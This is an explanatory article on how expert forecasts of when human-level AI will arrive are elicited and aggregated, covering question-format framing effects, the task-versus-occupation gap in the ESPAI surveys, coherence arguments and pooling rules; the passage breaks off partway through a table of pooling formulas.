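# Eliciting and aggregating inconsistent expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

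## How experts are asked when advanced AI will arrive, and what consistency requires

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. In artificial intelligence, the quantity is most often the year in which machines will match or exceed people at nearly all kinds of work. The answers vary with the wording of the question, sometimes by decades, and analysts disagree about how to handle this. Some average across wordings. Others would correct the answers mathematically, elicit them with more care, report them as ranges, or decline to use them. Each proposal depends on a view of what a forecast of a date consists of and what makes two such forecasts contradict each other.

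### Surveys since 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the earliest known poll, taken in 1972 among 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they were split roughly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Michie published so little about the method that it is unclear who ran the poll, and Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe the sample differently, as people attending a lecture series in London (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). They adapted their questionnaire from several earlier elicitations, in particular one on how airborne particles affect the climate (*How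 long until human-level AI?*, 2011). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people, including conference participants, members of a Greek professional association and the hundred most cited AI authors, and received 170 replies (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

Two organisations now run such surveys repeatedly. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions each month to experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier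 forecasting tournaments).

ESPAI's central question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Müller and Bostrom had used the same term for a less demanding standard, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Comparing dates across surveys therefore takes some care, even before considering differences in question wording.

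### One curve, two formats

A complete forecast of when HLMI will arrive is a cumulative distribution, a curve giving, for each year, the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. A single year cannot express the forecaster's uncertainty. For example, an imaginary researcher, Ruth, makes her forecast in 2026. Her curve starts near zero, reaches 10% in 2030, 30% in 2036 and 50% in 2045, passes 52% in 2046, and then flattens, reaching 85% in 2076 and 90% in 2090.

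Survey designers can't fit the whole curve into a questionnaire, so they collect a few points on it, usually three. In the fixed-years format, they name a year and ask for the probability that the event happens by then. Ruth finds 2036 on the bottom axis, goes up to the curve and reads off 30%. For 2046 and 2076 she reads 52% and 85%. In the fixed-probabilities format, they name a probability and ask for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. Ruth starts at 10%, 50% and 90% on the side axis, goes across to the curve and drops down to 2030, 2045 and 2090.

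These six answers have no number in common, but they match, meaning that one rising curve passes through all of them. If Ruth had named 2045 as her 50% year and then given 30% for 2046, no rising curve could pass through both answers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a report on the first ESPAI round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the formats as "logically equivalent" apart from the different points they sample. They note that earlier surveys of AI timelines had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists studying forecasting had used fixed years. They found no clear guidance in either literature on which is more accurate.

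The ESPAI researchers turn each respondent's three points into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, and choosing the curve that passes closest to the points. They then average the fitted curves across respondents and take the headline year from where the average crosses 50%. Every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, so each fitted forecast implies that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, whatever the respondent thought. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", and 28 of 170 did so when asked for the year of a 90% chance.

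### The conditions of coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the rules of probability and with the logical relations between the events. Forecasts of arrival dates must meet three conditions to be coherent.

In a consistent forecast, the probability that HLMI has arrived by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. If HLMI arrives by 2040, it has also arrived by 2050, so 2050 must have at least as high a probability as 2040. In the fixed-probabilities format, this means the 90% year cannot be earlier than the 50% year.

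Probabilities for non-overlapping outcomes that cover all cases must sum to 1. Ruth's curve implies 30% for the years up to 2036, 22% for 2037 to 2046, 33% for 2047 to 2076, and 15% for everything else, including the possibility that HLMI never comes. People easily overlook that last portion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the LEAP round of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panelists then gave years on the assumption that this happens, and the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A single forecaster with exactly those answers would have an overall probability of 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three quarters of 80%). Her even-odds year therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, and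 2050 is the year of a 50% chance only on the assumption that the panelists will agree before 2100.

If one event implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. AI Impacts relies on this when it combines questions about human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 5% within a hundred years must put it at 5% or more over all time. The condition also applies to ESPAI's second measure of human-level performance, full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, FAOL must be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year, and its median can be no later. In the 2023 survey, however, the median for FAOL was 69 years later than the median for HLMI. This breaks the condition only if the implication holds, and Grace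 and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable".

### The betting argument

The usual argument for coherence goes back to work by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a probability as a price. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if HLMI exists by the end of 2045 and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives that event a probability of 0.50 should regard 50 cents as a fair price for the ticket and be willing to buy or sell it for that amount.

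Suppose Ruth, asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, says 2045. This values a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives by 2045 at 50 cents. Asked on another page for the probability of HLMI by 2045, she says 30%, which values the same ticket at 30 cents. A bookmaker who notices can use her first answer to sell her the ticket for 50 cents and her second to buy an identical ticket from her for 30 cents. If HLMI arrives by 2045, she collects $1 on one ticket and owes $1 on the other. If it doesn't, neither ticket pays. She loses 20 cents either way, and she could have known this before any news about AI arrived. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

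Violating the other conditions loses money in the same way. For example, a forecaster who gives HLMI a 0.40 probability of arriving by 2040 and a 0.30 probability of arriving by 2050 will pay 40 cents for a 2040 ticket and sell a 2050 ticket for 30 cents. If HLMI arrives by 2040, or has not arrived by 2050, she loses 10 cents. If it arrives in between, she loses $1.10, because she must pay $1 on the 2050 ticket and her 2040 ticket is worthless.

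The bookmaker is hypothetical, but the certain loss shows that Ruth has valued the same thing at two prices, at least one of which must misstate what she thinks it is worth. The argument assumes that a person has a single price at which she will both buy and sell. If Ruth would pay at most 30 cents for the ticket and sell it for no less than 50, the bookmaker cannot profit from the gap. People who think experts' beliefs are imprecise start from this point.

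### Coherent forecasts can still be wrong

The betting argument doesn't show that coherent forecasts are accurate. A person's probability curve for HLMI can rise smoothly and still put its arrival in the wrong century, and a bookmaker would need to know something about AI to be sure of winning money from her.

Accuracy needs a separate measure, and a common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The average curve from the 2016 ESPAI round gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, that is, by 2025. It did not arrive, so the forecast scores (0.10 − 0) squared, or 0.01. A coherent forecaster who had said 60% would score 0.36. Someone who contradicted herself, saying 10% in one wording and 5% in another, would score 0.01 and 0.0025, and would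 beat the coherent forecaster with both answers. (Mathematicians have proved that some coherent set of numbers would have served her better still, which is the starting point for those who want to correct answers mathematically.)

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since anyone who gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving by 2025 would have a perfect score of zero. Judging forecasters takes many resolved questions, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. By contrast, an analyst can check coherence as soon as the answers come in, which probably explains some of the attention it gets.

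### Three kinds of inconsistency

People call expert forecasts inconsistent for three different reasons, and the betting argument applies directly to only one of them.

Surveys occasionally show individual experts contradicting themselves. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, 7 of the 164 completed questionnaires had years in the wrong order or blank entries for at least one scenario, and the researchers discarded those answers. Few surveys are designed to detect more. ESPAI gives each participant only one format, to avoid confusion, so it never observes the same person answering in both. Experts can also change their forecasts over time without contradicting themselves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) went back in 2019 to people who had taken part in 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. A respondent who changed her dates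 after three years of news may have been coherent both times.

Randomly assigned groups may answer differently when a question is worded differently. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference, and it accounts for most of the evidence of inconsistency in AI timelines. In 2023 the even-odds date for HLMI was 34 years away among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. Respondents were assigned a format at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average, and the gap must come from the wording or, in part, from fitting curves to different points. Some respondents would therefore have described a different curve had they been in the other group, but the comparison doesn't show how many, or how much each curve would have changed. It also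 doesn't show that anyone holds both views at once, since a respondent who saw her two answers side by side might withdraw one.

Experts may also disagree with each other. In the 2016 round, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Each respondent could still have been coherent. If Ruth prices the ticket at 0.50 and a colleague prices it at 0.30, a bookmaker can trade with both for a certain profit of 20 cents, but neither of them is certain to lose, because either bet may win. Baum and colleagues' 21 respondents similarly disagreed over whether a machine would first pass for human in conversation, match a third-grade pupil or do Nobel-quality science, and no order is logically required. Clearer definitions would remove some of this disagreement, but not all of it. According to Sarma and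 colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

The headline 2023 median for HLMI, 2047, comes from a curve averaged over 1,714 people and over both question formats with equal weight. The curve's width combines each respondent's own uncertainty, the disagreement among respondents, and the effect of asking half of them a different question.

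## The inconsistencies found in surveys of AI experts

### Years or probabilities

Four surveys of AI researchers between 2016 and 2023 randomly assigned respondents to either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format. In all four, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied later dates than those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

The 2016 round of ESPAI had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Grace and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicted each respondent's even-odds date for HLMI. With gender, seniority, citations and region held constant, the fixed-probabilities group gave waiting times about 29% shorter than the other respondents. (The coefficient on the logarithm of years was −0.34, and e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71.) This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044),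 and the region where a respondent had studied mattered far more. But the researchers saw an effect of question format in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies.

The effect was larger in the 2019 survey that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which drew 296 usable responses from authors at the same two conferences. Most respondents forecast a milder milestone than ESPAI's, the point at which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format produced forecasts that were 57% fewer years away, so a group that would put the milestone 40 years away in the other format would put it about 17 years away in this one. When Zhang and colleagues included both personal characteristics and features of the survey in one regression, format was the only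 significant predictor, although where a respondent had studied had mattered in a simpler model.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 875 people gave years for HLMI and 837 gave probabilities. The 17-year and 34-year waits for these two groups come from curves that the researchers fitted to the answers, so part of the gap could in principle have come from the fitting. The raw answers rule this out as the main cause. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the medians before any processing:

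| Group | Median answers for HLMI |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

At 20 years, the fixed-years group's median probability is 30% and the other group's is 50%, and no single curve can pass through both points. The fixed-years group's forecasts also take twice as long to reach 10% (10 years rather than 5) and 50% (40 years rather than 20).

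Individuals' answers differed much more within each format than typical answers did between formats. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the middle 70% of them gave answers from 7 to 50 years. When they were asked for the probability within 20 years, the range was 4% to 75%. Knowing the format therefore reveals little about what a particular researcher thinks. The format does matter for the summary figure, because disagreement among individuals partly cancels out in a median, while a shift that affects half the sample in one direction does not.

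The effect also appears in forecasts of nearer and more clearly defined events. Respondents in 2023 forecast when machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median probability for 2043 was 50%, but only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point that late.

### Tasks or occupations

An even larger gap separates ESPAI's two measures of human-level performance, HLMI, which concerns every task, and FAOL, which concerns every occupation. For both, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues give these dates for the three rounds:

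| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL samples were smaller (97, 202 and 774 answers, against 259, 461 and 1,714 for HLMI), but a gap this large in three consecutive rounds is not a sampling accident. The gap is much narrower at the 10% level, at 11, 21 and 10 years. It also appears in the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for the next 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

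This is surprising because HLMI seems to include FAOL. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. A job may also require things that people would leave out when listing its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next or taking responsibility for the result. These are tasks too, but a respondent with a few minutes for the question may not have counted them.

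The questions differed in more than the choice of noun. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a person who expects a war or an economic collapse could coherently give FAOL a later date. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Using the published method, Adamczewski finds that the average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve has passed 50%. If the instruction were the only difference, respondents would have to think there was at most a 40% chance (20% divided by 50%) of science escaping major disruption until then, which would be a remarkably bleak view for the average AI researcher.

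The order of the questions differed as well. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates for FAOL. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations suggested by their trial interviews. People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or they may take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their workers, despite the instruction. The researchers say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

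In 2023, respondents also expected the individual jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to become automatable later than HLMI. Asking about even one occupation therefore seems to produce a later date, and the delay does not depend on the word "all" in the FAOL question or on respondents having just named the hardest job to automate. Similarly, respondents expected one task to take longer than all tasks together. The combined forecast was 24 years for HLMI and 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These two forecasts can be reconciled, because human workers have not solved most of those problems either, and a machine could be better than people at every task without solving one.

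Answers to the two question formats conflict less for FAOL than for HLMI. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 and 90% in 100. In the fixed-years group they were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A single curve can pass through all six points if it stays at 10% from year 40 to year 50. But this is weak evidence that the format made no difference, because the fixed-years answers cover the next 50 years and the fixed-probabilities answers mostly cover the 50 years after that.

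ESPAI also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extrapolating each answer at a constant pace gave a median of 19 years until the respondent's area reached human level, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This does not show that the HLMI date is right, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything. Most respondents also thought progress had been speeding up, which would make 19 years too long.

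People who read about the survey's forecasts in other works usually see the date for HLMI without the one for FAOL, so they don't see the gap between the two. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Whether anyone contradicted themselves

Different people answered the different versions in each of these comparisons, so no respondent is known to have given two incompatible dates. ESPAI gave each participant only one format and asked them about only one of the two measures. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post that reproduces the results page, quotes AI Impacts as asking some participants about HLMI and "others" about FAOL. The 69-year gap is therefore a difference between two groups of researchers. A researcher who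 had seen both questions might have defended the difference instead of withdrawing one of her dates.

The survey can reveal only one kind of incoherence within a single person's answers, where an event is given a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers (3% of the answers) from 206 participants (about 7% of the people who answered questions about milestones) before analysing the 2023 data. In 2022 they removed 92 answers from 38 people, and Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 respondents in 2019 for the same fault.

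Many of these people had probably misread the question. Suppose someone answers 50% for the next 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 20% for 50 years. These figures are impossible as cumulative probabilities, which can't fall over time, but they add up to 100%, as they would if she had split her probability among three separate periods. Grace and colleagues noticed this pattern, and when a participant gave falling probabilities on one question, they also discarded any of her other answers whose figures summed to 100%. This removed a further 117 answers from 67 people. Almost no one visibly contradicts themselves in the published results, partly because the survey gave people few chances to do so and partly because the researchers removed the cases they found.

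The paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds came out in a journal in October 2025. AI Impacts later wrote in its FAQ that the results of the 2024 round were "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared since, so the 2023 figures remain the latest in the series.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording on record comes from people who were not AI experts, and who were estimating the probability of human extinction rather than a date. In a 2023 study of existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public with college degrees to state this probability in one of two formats. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after reading examples of unlikely events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second,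 as Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

One group had both a different scale and a list of very small numbers to look at, so the comparison does not show which of the two lowered the answers. People who have just read a figure for lightning may choose a similar figure because it is in front of them. It is also possible that people typing a percentage never consider anything below 1%.

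The finding bears on ESPAI because its respondents also gave a median of 5% when asked about extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI. If college graduates write "5%" when they mean one in several million, AI researchers might do the same. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. The many answers of 10% or 50% are also hard to explain this way. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that found the effect, and that nobody has shown the "1 in X" answers to be more reliable. If considering other rare events made people cut their estimates by a factor of thousands, researchers who had thought hard about the risk should give much lower figures than the rest, but in ESPAI their figures were similar or somewhat higher.

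These replies are a good answer to the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but a weaker one to the possibility that many people have no particular number in mind and write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning". Such people would not secretly believe the chance is one in 15 million, but a list of examples such as lightning strikes might still persuade them to say so. Comparing researchers who have thought a lot about the subject with those who have thought little doesn't settle this either, since people who are already worried are more likely to spend time on it. Giving AI researchers both versions would test this directly, but neither organisation has reported doing so.

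### A vote share reported as a probability

Inconsistency can also arise when someone writes up the experts' answers. This happened with one of the first questions the Forecasting Research Institute put to its LEAP panel in 2025. Panelists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report, published that November, treated this predicted share of panelists as a probability and said the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

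A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Bouchard compares it to an election forecast in which a candidate is expected to win 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how far apart the figures can be. Imagine an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. She also thinks the panel is somewhat excitable, with a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" even if progress is not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

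0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. She believes in rapid progress at 23% and should answer 36%.

That is still a probability that the panel will reach a verdict, but the institute had asked for a share of panelists. Suppose the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. As titotal explains, her best single answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, she should give the average of the two percentages, weighted by how likely each is, which is again 36%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should give the more likely percentage, 20%. The institute used squared errors, but few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey.

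By the same arithmetic, an expert with these views of the panel who gave the published figure of 23% would believe there was only about a 4% chance of rapid progress, because 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 is roughly 0.23. Another expert who answered 23% might have misread the question and given her own probability of rapid progress. There is reason to think that some did misread it. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it description of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misunderstood it. The answers mix the two readings in unknown proportions, and no later correction can separate them.

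The institute revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended asking what panelists will say, on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so a question about progress itself could never be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that asking about the panel also helps with stubborn respondents. If Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of his colleagues' answers is more useful than his own answer. Karger added that this point had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepts this and notes that the question was one of 18, but points out that it was among the few about AI progress in general and that the institute had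 quoted it twice in its announcement.

The defence explains why the institute would want a question of this kind, but not why it should be the only one. titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, and then asking what the panel will say. The first answer would show what the expert believes, and the second could be scored.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. With this as the slowest option, respondents might take a good deal of progress for granted. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that some panelists took the opposite view and thought the slow scenario had already come true. Nobody has tested the question with different scenarios, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

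### A median with a condition attached

LEAP's 2026 figures for AGI can also mislead, though less seriously. The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts gave that only an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in its text, but the heading above it mentions only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

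The unconditional date can be estimated from the published figures. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A probability of 62.5% is halfway between these, which puts the unconditional date in the middle of 2057. This estimate is only illustrative, because it assumes that the curve is straight between the two points and treats the medians of three separate answers as if one person had given them. The direction of the change does not depend on either assumption, because anyone who thinks the event might never happen must have a later even-odds date overall than conditionally.

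The ESPAI median for HLMI has its own condition, that science continues without major disruption. The two surveys' dates therefore rest on different assumptions and refer to different achievements. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. HLMI includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people. HLMI is the harder standard, yet the ESPAI researchers in 2023 gave it an earlier date than the LEAP experts in 2026 gave AGI. The two groups were different people answering at different times, and the LEAP experts were also predicting when a majority of their colleagues would be convinced that AGI had arrived, which could be some years after it did.

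### Fast progress and modest growth

Some forecasts look contradictory because they concern two quantities that people expect to move together. In a 2026 survey, economists gave high odds to fast AI progress but forecast only modest economic growth. These answers seem incompatible to anyone who expects capable AI to transform the economy.

A forecast of modest growth can be consistent with a substantial chance of fast progress. The rules of probability require only that a person's overall growth forecast equal the average of her forecasts with and without fast progress, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, an imaginary economist who gives fast progress a 50% chance, and expects growth of 2% a year without it and 3% with it, should forecast 2.5% overall. If she forecast 2% and kept her other answers, she would contradict herself.

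Her view that fast progress would add only one percentage point may be mistaken, but it is a claim about economics. New abilities raise output only when businesses use them, and according to the instructions for LEAP's scenarios, regulation, social norms and slow integration could all hinder this. She might also expect the growth to come after the period she was asked about. Or she may have imagined one future when answering the question about AI and another when answering the question about growth. The two headline figures are not enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to ask the same economist for her growth forecast overall and under each scenario, then check whether her answers are consistent.

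## The view that averaging recovers what experts believe

The simplest response to these inconsistencies is to average the answers. On this view, Ruth has a real opinion about when HLMI will arrive, and her answer to each question is that opinion plus an error from the wording and another of her own, from haste or rounding. If some errors make dates too early and others make them too late, an average over many people and several wordings should come close to the average opinion.

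### The case for averaging

Random individual errors largely cancel out when many people's answers are averaged. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their average was within a pound of the true figure, 1,198 pounds. The 2023 ESPAI answers were far more scattered. When respondents estimated the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50. That would mean a standard deviation of about 21 years if the answers followed a bell curve, though this is rough because they have a long tail of distant dates. The average of 875 such answers would have a standard error of only 21/√875, or about 0.7 years. Grace and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument, saying that few respondents can be close to the truth when their answers differ so much, but that averages of many noisy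 predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields.

A similar argument applies to question wordings. Ruth probably puts her answer together from whatever comes to mind when she is asked, rather than reading it off a probability curve she has already worked out. A question that names a year may bring up different considerations from one that names a probability, so her two answers together would draw on more of what she knows than either alone.

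Averaging also has an advantage that doesn't depend on which question format is better. Suppose the average respondent's real even-odds date for HLMI were 20 years away. The fixed-probabilities figure of 17 years would be wrong by 3 years and the fixed-years figure of 34 would be wrong by 14, so their mean squared error would be 102.5 (the average of 9 and 196). The midpoint, 25.5 years, would be wrong by 5.5, for a squared error of 30.25. The difference of 72.25 is the square of half the gap between the two figures, so it would be the same whatever the real date was. Someone who can't tell which format is better will therefore have a lower squared error, on average, by taking the midpoint than by picking a format at random.

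ESPAI gives every respondent the same weight. An analyst could instead give more weight to experts whose answers are more coherent or who do better on test questions. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages have often beaten more elaborate schemes. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate the best weights from past forecasts, and errors in those estimates reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it. The review recommends simple averages when there is little history to learn from, and there is almost none for forecasts of HLMI.

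### From three answers to a headline year

The ESPAI researchers start by cleaning the answers. If a respondent writes "2033" when asked for a number of years, the researchers subtract the current year. In 2022 they replaced "never" and "infinity" with the longest wait any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they replaced them with 100,000,000 years.

The gamma curve they then fit to each person's three points is the one that minimises

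(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where the p's are the probabilities in the respondent's answers and the q's are the curve's probabilities for the same years. A gamma curve can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Ruth is an easy case. Her 10%, 50% and 90% years are 4, 19 and 64 years away, and one gamma curve that passes exactly through her 50% point gives 14% at 4 years and 90% at 64.

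Next, they average the curves year by year. The combined probability for 2047, for example, is the mean of all 1,714 fitted probabilities for that year. The headline date is when the average reaches 50%.

Some of the result comes from the shape of the gamma curve rather than from respondents' answers. In the fixed-years format, the HLMI question stops at 40 years ahead. (Most other milestones go to 50, but the researchers kept a mistake from an earlier round so that rounds would be comparable.) The median answer for 40 years was 50%, so many people in this group put even odds later than any year in the question, and their dates are extrapolated from the fitted curve. This problem is worse for FAOL, where the median answer for 50 years was only 10%, so most of that group's even-odds dates are extrapolations.

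The published charts also show a 95% confidence band around the average curve. The band shows the sampling uncertainty in the average rather than the range of opinion, and it is narrow because the sample is large. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### A reanalysis of the 2023 answers

Adamczewski tried alternatives at each step and found that curve fitting, which looks like the weakest part of the procedure, has little effect on the result. Some of the individual fits are very bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The squared-error formula tolerates this because 0.9 and 0.9998 are only about 0.1 apart. Adamczewski prefers a formula called log loss,

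−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

which grows without limit if q approaches 1 while p stays at 0.9. He estimates that the squared-error method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly. In the worst cases the curve passes exactly through two points and misses the 10% or 90% point altogether.

He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The average didn't change much with these curves, the new formula, or several other standard families of curves. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, though part of the reason is probably that most of the original fits were acceptable.

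Two other changes had large effects. He took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, treating tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. Because more people had answered about HLMI, he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. The combined effect appears in the last row:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
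| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of exact-fit curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% year for FAOL is 2116 in the paper by Grace and colleagues and 2110 in Adamczewski's table.)

The merged 80% date, 2103, is earlier than both of the dates it replaces because it comes from a median instead of a mean. Merging alone could not have made it earlier than both, since the mean of two sets of curves always lies between their separate means. A mean cannot reach 80% while a fifth of the curves are still close to zero, so the year 2843 reflects a minority who think FAOL is extremely distant or will never happen. A median reaches 80% as soon as half of the curves do. At early dates, the median stays low while most people give low probabilities, even if a minority give high ones, so the median curve starts rising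 later than the mean curve and then rises more steeply.

Adamczewski merges the two results on the grounds that readers will remember only one number. Works citing the survey mostly gave the HLMI date alone, so in practice reporting the results separately meant that people heard only the earlier date. A merged date makes it harder to pick the result that suits one's argument. Merging is sensible if tasks and occupations are two descriptions of one achievement, but if respondents took them to be different achievements, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast for either.

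He has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence in the median, which he chose largely for convenience. He suggests summarizing the forecasts with probabilities rather than a single year: the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### Five pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula, such as the mean or the median, that combines several people's probabilities into one. In the table, pᵢ is expert i's probability for an event, Qᵢ(u) is the year in which her curve reaches probability u, and all n experts have equal weight.

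| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | p = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n |
| Median | p = the middle value of p₁, …, pₙ |
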